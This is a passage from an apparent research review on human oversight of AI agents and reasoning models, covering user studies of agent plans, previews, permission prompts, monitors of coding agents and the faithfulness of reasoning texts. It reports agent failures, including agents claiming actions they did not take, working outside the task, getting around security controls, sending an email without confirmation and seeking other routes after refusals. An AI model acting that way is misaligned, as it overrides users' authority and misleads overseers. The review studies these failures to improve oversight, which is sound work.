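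To test this, an experiment could randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, while giving everyone the same cases and the same AI. The AI should fail in a way that people could learn to recognise from its explanations, as Pat might learn that the aircraft's predictions go wrong in crosswinds. After enough practice, everyone would judge new cases without feedback. The researchers would count how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and compare the results of people working with the AI with those of people alone and the AI alone. If Berger and colleagues are correct, people who practised with both explanations and feedback should do best on the new cases, and the benefit of having both should be greater than the two separate benefits added together.

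The content of the feedback could also vary. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests telling people the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how both they and the AI did. This would help separate what people learn about the AI from what they learn about themselves. For agents, the experiment would also need a system whose own actions affect what happens next, which neither Ahn nor Jones and their colleagues included.

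### Tools for replaying a mission

To compare what an agent did with what they expected, people need a convenient way to review its actions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for replaying sessions in which a person and an AI agent build a house together in Minecraft. The tool plays two videos, one from each partner's point of view, synchronised on a single timeline. Markers on the timeline show where the agent made a decision, so the user doesn't have to watch everything again.

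The user can also type questions to a language model. The model receives a description of the mission, a log of events and the current time in the video, but it can't see the video. In one example, the user notices that the agent kept chopping wood after the person already had enough for the whole house. The user asks which phase of its decision rules the agent was in, and can then plan around that behaviour in the next game. One of the available agents follows a decision tree, and the log records the branch it used, so the answer can draw on the actual cause of the behaviour. The language model may still report this cause inaccurately. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always correctly.

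This tool mainly helps users compare what they expected with what the agent did. The decision-tree agent doesn't predict future states, so the log has no predictions to compare with the results. For an agent that does make predictions, such as the one in Tug of War, the same timeline could mark the moments when the actual state differed most from the predicted one. Those moments would often be good places to start looking, although some of the differences would be due to chance.

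Gu and colleagues proposed a user study but did not report running one. Participants would build a house with the agent three times, and some would use the tool after each game. The researchers would introduce random errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and test whether participants could tell why it had behaved unexpectedly. Military debriefs sort mistakes into the same three groups. The distinction is useful because different errors can look the same on the video. An agent that chops too much wood may have misjudged how much its partner has, may be following a bad rule, or may have failed to carry out a decision to stop.

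## Plans, previews and action records of language-model agents

Agents that browse the web, edit files and write code rarely leave a record as exact as the Minecraft agent's log of its decision rules. Their users may see a plan before the work starts, a request for approval before certain steps, a running record of actions with screenshots, and a summary at the end. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that controls a browser, runs code and handles files, offers all four. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used it in three studies of how well people catch an agent's mistakes.

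### What the displays contain and omit

| Display | Considered actions | Predicted outcomes | Actual outcomes | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Rarely stated | None yet | Other ways to do the task; choices that only come up along the way |
| Preview or approval request | The next action | Sometimes a draft, often only a command | None yet | What the action will change and whether the user can undo it |
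| Running record | The actions the agent took | Occasional remarks | Screenshots and results | Sources it never opened; the meaning of a small choice |
| Final summary | A few main steps | None | The agent's own account of the result | Assumptions behind the answer |

The Tug of War screen shows purchases that the agent evaluated and rejected. These four displays normally don't show rejected options, and often there are none to show, because a language model can write its next action without scoring alternatives. The user may still need to know that alternatives existed. For example, if a website has a box for residents to tick and the agent leaves it empty, the agent has made an assumption, meaning a choice that affects the result but that the user didn't make.

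The record of actual outcomes can also be wrong. One person in the first study read in Magentic-UI's log that the agent had added three items to a food order, and believed the log, although the cart in the browser contained two.

### The aquarium task

The first study involved 12 employees of a large technology company who knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. One in nine finished attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart went wrong. Five of ten finished attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site also went wrong, mostly because the agent did not scroll far enough.

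The third task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the correct answer.

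Two other choices affected the result, but the researchers counted them as errors only if the participant had asked for something else. One was which ticket price to use, since prices varied by day. Three people noticed the variation. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. The other choice was the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed it, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

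An example with invented prices shows how much this can matter. Suppose the passes cost $280 in total, the two-year-old gets in free, and residents pay $10 less per ticket. On a busy day, an adult ticket costs $40 and a youth ticket costs $30. On a quiet day, they cost $32 and $24. The agent guesses that a youth ticket costs $20.

| What the agent assumes | Tickets for one visit | Four visits | Saving with passes |
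|---|---|---|---|
| Busy days, not residents, guessed youth price | $100 | $400 | $120 |
| Busy days, not residents, real youth price | $110 | $440 | $160 |
| Quiet days, not residents | $88 | $352 | $72 |
| Busy days, residents | $80 | $320 | $40 |
| Quiet days, residents | $58 | $232 | −$48 |

Correcting the guess changes the answer by $40. Residency and the choice of day together turn a good purchase into a bad one, and nobody could tell whether either assumption was wrong without asking the family.

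The plan would not reveal any of this, because the agent writes it before opening the ticket page, and a step such as "Look up the daily ticket prices" fits every row of the table. The agent would not ask for approval, since looking up prices commits the user to nothing. The running record probably contains a screenshot with the empty residency box and the selected date, but the user would have to find it among many others and realise that it mattered. The final summary could give $120 and a sensible calculation.

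A list of assumptions would show the user what the agent assumed about residency and the choice of day. A list of requirements could show that the agent never found the youth price, if the display distinguishes "not found" from "done".

The agent's assumption about residency was also inconsistent. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which displays all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI assumed that the visitor was a Washington resident. At the aquarium, where claiming residency requires ticking a box, it assumed that the visitor was not. Its choice seems to have depended on the layout of the page, so a user could not have learned to expect the same assumption every time.

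### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

People in the first study found the running record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the main actions in order. Another was a short written justification of the answer, with each claim linked to a screenshot. The third, called Specification, listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

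Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to nine finished tasks were correct. Each display came with three tasks of its own, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer.

| Display | Correct judgements, wrong answers | Correct judgements, right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
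| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Because no task appeared with more than one display, the errors in the Specification tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer on those tasks and opened the full record more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The study therefore justifies testing the list further, which the researchers did, but it is not good evidence that the list works better.

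Six of the 12 people wrote at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A reasonable process is good evidence for an answer only if wrong answers tend to come from unreasonable processes. Suppose 90 percent of runs that end in a right answer look reasonable, and so do 80 percent of runs that end in a wrong one. Someone who gave the answer a 50 percent chance of being right should raise that to only about 53 percent after seeing a reasonable process. In the aquarium example, a careful person would also find the ticket prices, find the pass price and subtract. The agent made its errors in carrying out those steps, and a flowchart doesn't show them because it gives only a sensible label for each step.

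Supporting evidence misled people in a similar way. A screenshot can prove that a price appeared on a page, but it doesn't show whether the price was right for this family or whether a better source existed. One participant complained that citations force people to check an answer by retracing the agent's steps. Another ranked the Specification display first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any."

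But people also needed to see the process. Several found the list hard to follow without knowing the order of events, and they ranked the full record best for checking an answer, although it was their least preferred display overall.

### Faster checks that caught no more errors

The third study combined the list with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the passage and screenshot behind it. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark that there was too little information to tell, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

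| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary record and 13 of 24 with the new interface. The small difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary record. So the new interface didn't help people catch more errors. It may have saved them about 40 seconds on each error they did catch, though the interval for that effect includes zero, and it seems to have made them more confident about the 11 they missed.

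Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The researchers had written the lists of requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to report that it had met it. One participant remarked that a tick looks "100% confident". A list of requirements can therefore repeat the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit. The researchers doubt that people would do this in everyday life.

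### Producing the list automatically

A product would need software to write these lists, and one approach is for the model to write them as it works. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system in which a language model produces code together with a list of the assumptions built into it, such as what format the data has or what should happen after an error. The programmer can confirm or change each one. Programmers therefore don't have to think of the right question in advance, but the model will leave out any assumption it fails to identify as one, and its written account may not match what drove its choices.

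Another approach uses a second model to monitor the agent. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of coding agents. A monitor has to identify choices that the user would want to check and locate the evidence for them. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population that the results describe, or score answers by similar meaning when the instructions called for an exact match.

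One of their tests uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection. The best score for identifying the disputed choice was 0.518 out of 1. Sun and colleagues also organised the record into a graph that links each request to the actions and results that followed. This raised the score for seven of the eight models, usually by less than 0.1. Monitors of this quality would leave many important choices off the list, and a short list can lead users to think there was nothing else to check. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study worried about this with displays that showed few or no assumptions.

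### Editing a plan before and during the work

An agent is easiest to correct at the planning stage, before it has acted. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers revise plans with their agents and supply parts of the solution in advance to help the agents avoid known pitfalls.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested agent planning with people who use spreadsheets but mostly don't program. Each of the 24 participants did one task with an agent that started work immediately and a similar task with one that first asked questions and proposed a plan of at most seven steps. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. If a participant skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan, which is a simple way to show users at least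 some of its assumptions.

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Fourteen praised the ability to edit it. Participants felt more in control with the plan than without it, although the finished spreadsheets had similar contents. Kumar and colleagues argue that a control can be valuable even if people rarely use it. It can improve how people feel about a tool, but it can't prevent an error if nobody uses it. The study compared the spreadsheets' contents but not their correctness, so it doesn't show whether reviewing a plan helps people catch mistakes.

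Questions before the work replaced some corrections afterwards. With the plan, people raised 14 percent of their requirements only after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet, compared with 41 percent without it. A question about residency would help the aquarium family in the same way, if the agent knew to ask it.

Other systems let people correct the agent partway through. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lets users go back to one step and change only that step. Their corrections averaged 13 words, compared with 28 when they had to write a new prompt for the whole task. Some users of the ordinary agent avoided asking for corrections because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet.

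*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that operates desktop programs by looking at the screen. Its plan stays visible throughout and separates completed steps from pending ones. Users can correct only the pending steps, by editing the plan, typing an instruction, or drawing on a screenshot, for example to show which of several similar boxes in a form they mean. The system then displays the revised plan next to the old one and waits for approval. It also proposes a recovery step without being asked if the agent keeps repeating actions while the screen stays the same.

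The researchers tested PLOVER on 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in an earlier evaluation. Working alone, the agent completed 12 and failed or only partly completed the other 26. On a second run of those 26, with a person stepping in about twice per task, it completed 17 fully and six partly. The person was the paper's first author, who knew the system well, and Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit. They did not rerun the 26 tasks without help, and some might have succeeded on another try, since the agent had already completed 12 of the 38 earlier failures without intervention. The experiment shows that an expert who has spotted an error can often repair it with a sentence or a mark on the screen, but it did not measure how often an ordinary user would spot the error.

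### Previews before an irreversible step

Some agent actions can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the user first.

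| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Sending an email | Checking an assignment before submission |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 |

All 20 students called the missing confirmation a risk. One said the agent should have paused even though the student had told it to send the email. A mistake in the assignment task could have been more serious, but the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. After the session, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation requests.

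Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and argue that it was about authorisation, not the quality of the work. The comments about the missing preview support this, but the email also received the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so quality may have contributed. Only one task involved sending anything. The study shows that people want to see the email before it is sent, but no student used a version with a preview, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a bad one.

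A preview of a command is often harder to understand than a preview of an email, because the email draft is what the recipient will get. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that script contains to run. In the terms used for game agents, the user sees the considered action without its predicted outcome. A list of the files that would change, or a trial run on a copy, would show the user that outcome.

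*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. It also describes how an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and could not tell whether it was still keeping within the limit.

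### What commercial agents show in 2026

Commercial products differ considerably in what they tell the user before an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found that the ChatGPT Actions feature and the agent Manus, in its default settings, asked for permission with almost no context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. A few tools, including Google's Gemini CLI, also explained the risk.

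Some products involve the user differently depending on the action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for approval or return the action to a person, who can change its details.

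In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and noted that, to protect private information, Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking their regular screenshots when the user is required to watch. The visual record is therefore missing the most sensitive part of the work, and a user whose attention wandered has no screenshots of it to review later.

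Plans are now standard in coding tools. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed these tools in June 2026, Cursor and VS Code kept the plan visible during the work, but most tools did not let users edit the plan in place or run only its first few steps. Cursor and Claude Code required users to answer every clarifying question. Microsoft has since added a planning mode to Excel Copilot, based on the prototype in the spreadsheet study.

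Requests to approve single actions are becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most of these requests for individual and team subscribers, and in October the company extended the change to most Claude apps. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

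An experiment by Anthropic is stronger evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers might have been more careful with their own files than in a test environment, but neither point is likely to account for such a large gap.

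Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they evidently engage more with a plan than with a string of commands, though some of those rejections may just mean that people had changed their minds. Unlike a plan or a list of assumptions, the automatic check looks only for dangerous actions, so it would not flag a residency box left unticked.

### What users say goes wrong

Laboratory tasks cover only a few kinds of mistake. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, excluding complaints that the agent wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

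| Failure | Share of reports | Display it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | Running record |
| It ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Plan |
| It departs from the expected course, such as an approved plan | 11.5% | Plan |
| It reports actions it did not take | 10.3% | Final summary |
| It works outside the task | 7.5% | Plan |
| It takes a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | Preview |

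These shares reflect what people post about, mostly in forums for programmers, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed 73 experienced users five short scenarios each and asked whether they had experienced the failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 categories). For example, they judged getting around a security control to be both serious and hard to notice.

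People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for. The difference could also be a selection effect, because anyone who had the failure but never noticed it couldn't report having had it.

Mittal and colleagues recommend trial runs before consequential tasks, a record organised by the user's goals instead of by time, and evidence at the end that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Some users already insist on such evidence. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant began reading the list of changed lines before accepting any work, because the version-control software produces that list, not the agent. A picture of the cart at checkout would have given similar independent evidence to the person whose log listed three items.

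## Written reasons and what readers take from them

Unlike a list of changed files, the reasons a language model gives for its answer aren't independent evidence. Different processes can produce reasons that look the same to a reader.

A reasoning text is what the model writes before it answers. A summary is a shorter version of the reasoning text, often written by another model. A justification is an explanation that a model writes after the answer. Suppose someone asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Any of these texts might contain "3 × 60 × 3 = 540 metres", and a reader couldn't tell from that line whether the model had used the multiplication to reach 540. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users what seem to be summaries, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

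### Faithfulness and understanding

Whether a text is faithful and whether a reader understands it correctly are separate questions, and each text can fail on either.

| Text | Could it have influenced the answer? | How it can be unfaithful | How a reader can misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Yes | It omits something that influenced the answer, or contains steps that had no effect | By assuming that the sentences that sound important were the ones that mattered |
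| Summary | No | It drops or distorts steps | By taking it for the whole of the reasoning |
| Justification | No | It gives reasons that played no part | By taking an argument for the answer as an account of how the model reached it |

Researchers can test whether a reasoning text is faithful by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes. For example, they could replace 60 with 50 in the text about James and let the model continue. If it still answers 540, the text is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer, although the model may have taken the 60 from the question again.

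A text can faithfully record a model's reasoning and still be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that the launch was in 1992, when it was in 1990, and subtracts. The answer is wrong, but the text may be a faithful record of the mistake.

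Summaries of a model's reasoning are another source of error. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries were much shorter than the reasoning behind them and could misrepresent it. For example, one summary covered only how to format the answer.

### Which sentence influenced which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They used 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving 15 school maths problems. To measure how one sentence influenced another, they deleted the earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later one again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so only the deletion could change the result.

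Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the ratings and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem, the reasoning text up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences to choose from. Deleting only one of the four would change the target sentence. As a hint, participants saw how the changed sentence would begin.

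Participants chose correctly 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best reached 48 percent. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did those who already knew about reasoning texts. Pooling participants' judgements helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular choice was right 40 percent of the time according to the body of the paper, or 42 percent according to its abstract.

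In one question, about James, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began a different sentence about what to find first. The earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint is an obvious choice, but the model still wrote the target sentence without it, presumably because the original problem gives the same figure.

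The example also shows that the test is narrow, because deleting a sentence reveals only whether the model needed it given the rest of the text. If two sentences contain the same fact, the model may use both, yet deleting either one might not change the answer. A sentence can also affect what the model writes next without affecting its answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that readers would misjudge what determined the answer, only that they can't read the text as they could read MYCIN's rules, where the rule on the screen was the one that had led to the question.

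Accuracy differed widely between the models included in the average. Participants were right 37.8 percent of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent with Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Readers seem to have partly understood DeepSeek-R1's text and been misled by Qwen-3's, although Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal.

### Flaws that readers notice and flaws they miss

People can notice that a sentence in a model's reasoning is wrong without knowing which sentences influenced the model. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read one reasoning text each. Each text discussed a picture and a short description of a situation, then gave a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some texts were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

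| Reasoning text | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, 1 to 7 | Trust in the system, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5 percent of people reported an error in a sound text, some of the 39.4 percent probably hadn't noticed the missing step. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture. When a step is missing, there is no faulty sentence or detail to find, much like the residency box that the agent left unticked in the aquarium task. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to mention, in which case it's debatable whether they missed an error. Missing steps were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues used a language model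 to judge the reasoning of six models on 200 similar situations.

People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound text (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing a flaw may well lower trust, but the researchers could not control who noticed, and people who disliked the verdict might have looked harder for a mistake.

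Park and colleagues also varied how confident the texts sounded. People reported an error in 50.4 percent of hesitantly worded texts and 40.5 percent of confidently worded ones. These averages seem to include the texts with sound reasoning, in which any reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at distinguishing sound from flawed reasoning.

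Language models given the same task were also worst at detecting missing steps. When asked a general question about errors, they found 31 percent of the missing steps. When given a description of the possible flaws, they found 79 percent, with no more false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, they found 90 percent, but they also wrongly flagged half of the sound texts. Future studies could test whether the description helps people as much.

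### Text that persuades and text that informs

Palod and colleagues compared the different texts directly. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups and paid a bonus for every correct judgement.

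False trust here means the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts. If someone accepts five answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 40 percent.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
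| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The justification was the only text that raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and justifications persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't support this for the reasoning text.

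The arguments for and against led to the least false trust. They are a sensible idea because they give readers objections they might not have thought of. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that readers who understand an argument for an answer mistake it for an account of how the AI found that answer. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the justifications and 56.5 percent of the reasoning texts. But the justifications came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in producing the answers.

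Readers sometimes judged answers more accurately when they disliked the reasoning text. When they rated a text as helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. A muddled text may be a sign that the answer is wrong, and readers can react to it even if they can't check any of the steps.

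### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles, picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes that follows a hidden pattern. They chose a panel, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their choice after each. The explanation was either a short text or a heat map showing which parts of the image affected the AI's answer.

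| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy and left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing its explanation barely changed their accuracy but made them more confident in choices that were wrong about half the time. The screen showed students that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, but they could not have matched that figure by copying its answers. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 trials in a follow-up analysis, or about 52 percent.

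In a second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI's answer was right for six of the ten puzzles, so a student who copied every answer would have scored 60 percent. Students working alone got 24.6 percent right. With the AI's answer, they got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right, and their scores did not differ significantly whether they also saw a written explanation, a heat map, the probability the AI gave each option, or nothing more.

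The results were different when 80 students answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Each student saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, again six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
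| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Seeing the model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points over seeing its answers alone. Six in ten of the answers were right, and students followed these 26.7 points more often, which added 16 points to accuracy (0.6 × 26.7). They also corrected wrong answers 20 points more often, which added the other 8 (0.4 × 20). Two thirds of the gain therefore came from accepting right answers. Students who saw the explanations still failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they received.

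The improvement in corrections is less certain than the improvement in accuracy. There were 38 corrections instead of 22, and the paper reports an identical test statistic for both improvements, so one of the statistics is probably a misprint.

### When the reader can check the steps

These results would make sense if a written explanation helps people judge an answer when they can check its steps. In a logic question, the reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the passage and possible answers on the screen. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations help only when people can verify the answer.

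Cohen and colleagues also suggest that the difference between words and shapes may matter, but point out that their experiments differed in many other ways, including the models and the quality of the explanations. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers sometimes supplied the counts. Bad explanations could have produced the same result. The puzzles may also meet the condition, since a reader can check a claim such as "each row contains three triangles" by looking.

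Park's results fit the condition well. Readers caught most contradictions and invented details, which they could check against the text or the picture, but missed most omissions. This suggests a limit to checking, since reviewing the written steps won't reveal one that was left out.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning text seemed to help people judge answers to exam problems most when checking should have been hardest. When people said they could not solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 46.7 percent of the time if they saw only the answer and 58.9 percent if they also saw the reasoning text. When they said they already knew the solution, they did better with the answer alone (80.0 percent compared with 63.6), though these two figures seem to rest on very few judgements.

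However, people can sometimes check a step without being able to solve the problem, as in the factorial example. They may also have noticed signs of confusion in the text. If so, a product that polishes its explanations could remove a useful warning.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the form of an explanation affects how easily people can check its steps. Fifty people looked for errors that the researchers had planted in reasoning by GPT-5. The table leaves out two of the six formats, the brief direct answer and the version chosen by majority vote.

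| Format | Errors located | False alarms on sound texts | Favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps did best, although slightly more people preferred the version with a plan. A plan can be reasonable even when the mistake is in how it was carried out, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with the flowcharts of an agent's work.

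The figures are less reliable than they look. Each person judged six versions of the same problem, so someone who had just read a correct version could spot a changed number in the next. The researchers also planted errors in factual questions in only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so plain steps had an easier set of errors. There were also few false alarms. Judging from the percentages, there were about 2 in 26 readings for plain steps and 5 in 24 for the smaller problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

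Real reasoning texts are also much longer than the ones in this experiment, which averaged about four steps. Chen and colleagues gave a flawed text to nine experienced users of reasoning models. Several complained about its length, and four of the nine said they could not trace premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

Their tool, ReasonDiag, does some of the checking for the reader. It splits the text into steps, looks up factual claims on the web, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In the Hubble example, the search should flag the date the model gave, while the logic program should accept the subtraction because it follows from that date. The reader can then see which later steps depend on the mistake. Chen and colleagues report that the tool helped 16 people in interviews, but measuring how much it improves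 accuracy would require a controlled comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. An interface built on that reasoning will have fewer steps to show, a problem that better tools for reading it can't solve.

### Checking an answer and understanding the system

Levy's participants could presumably have checked every sum in the texts they read, since the problems came from school maths. They still could not tell which sentences had influenced which. Checking the steps helps a reader judge an answer, but it doesn't give them an accurate mental model of the system that produced it.

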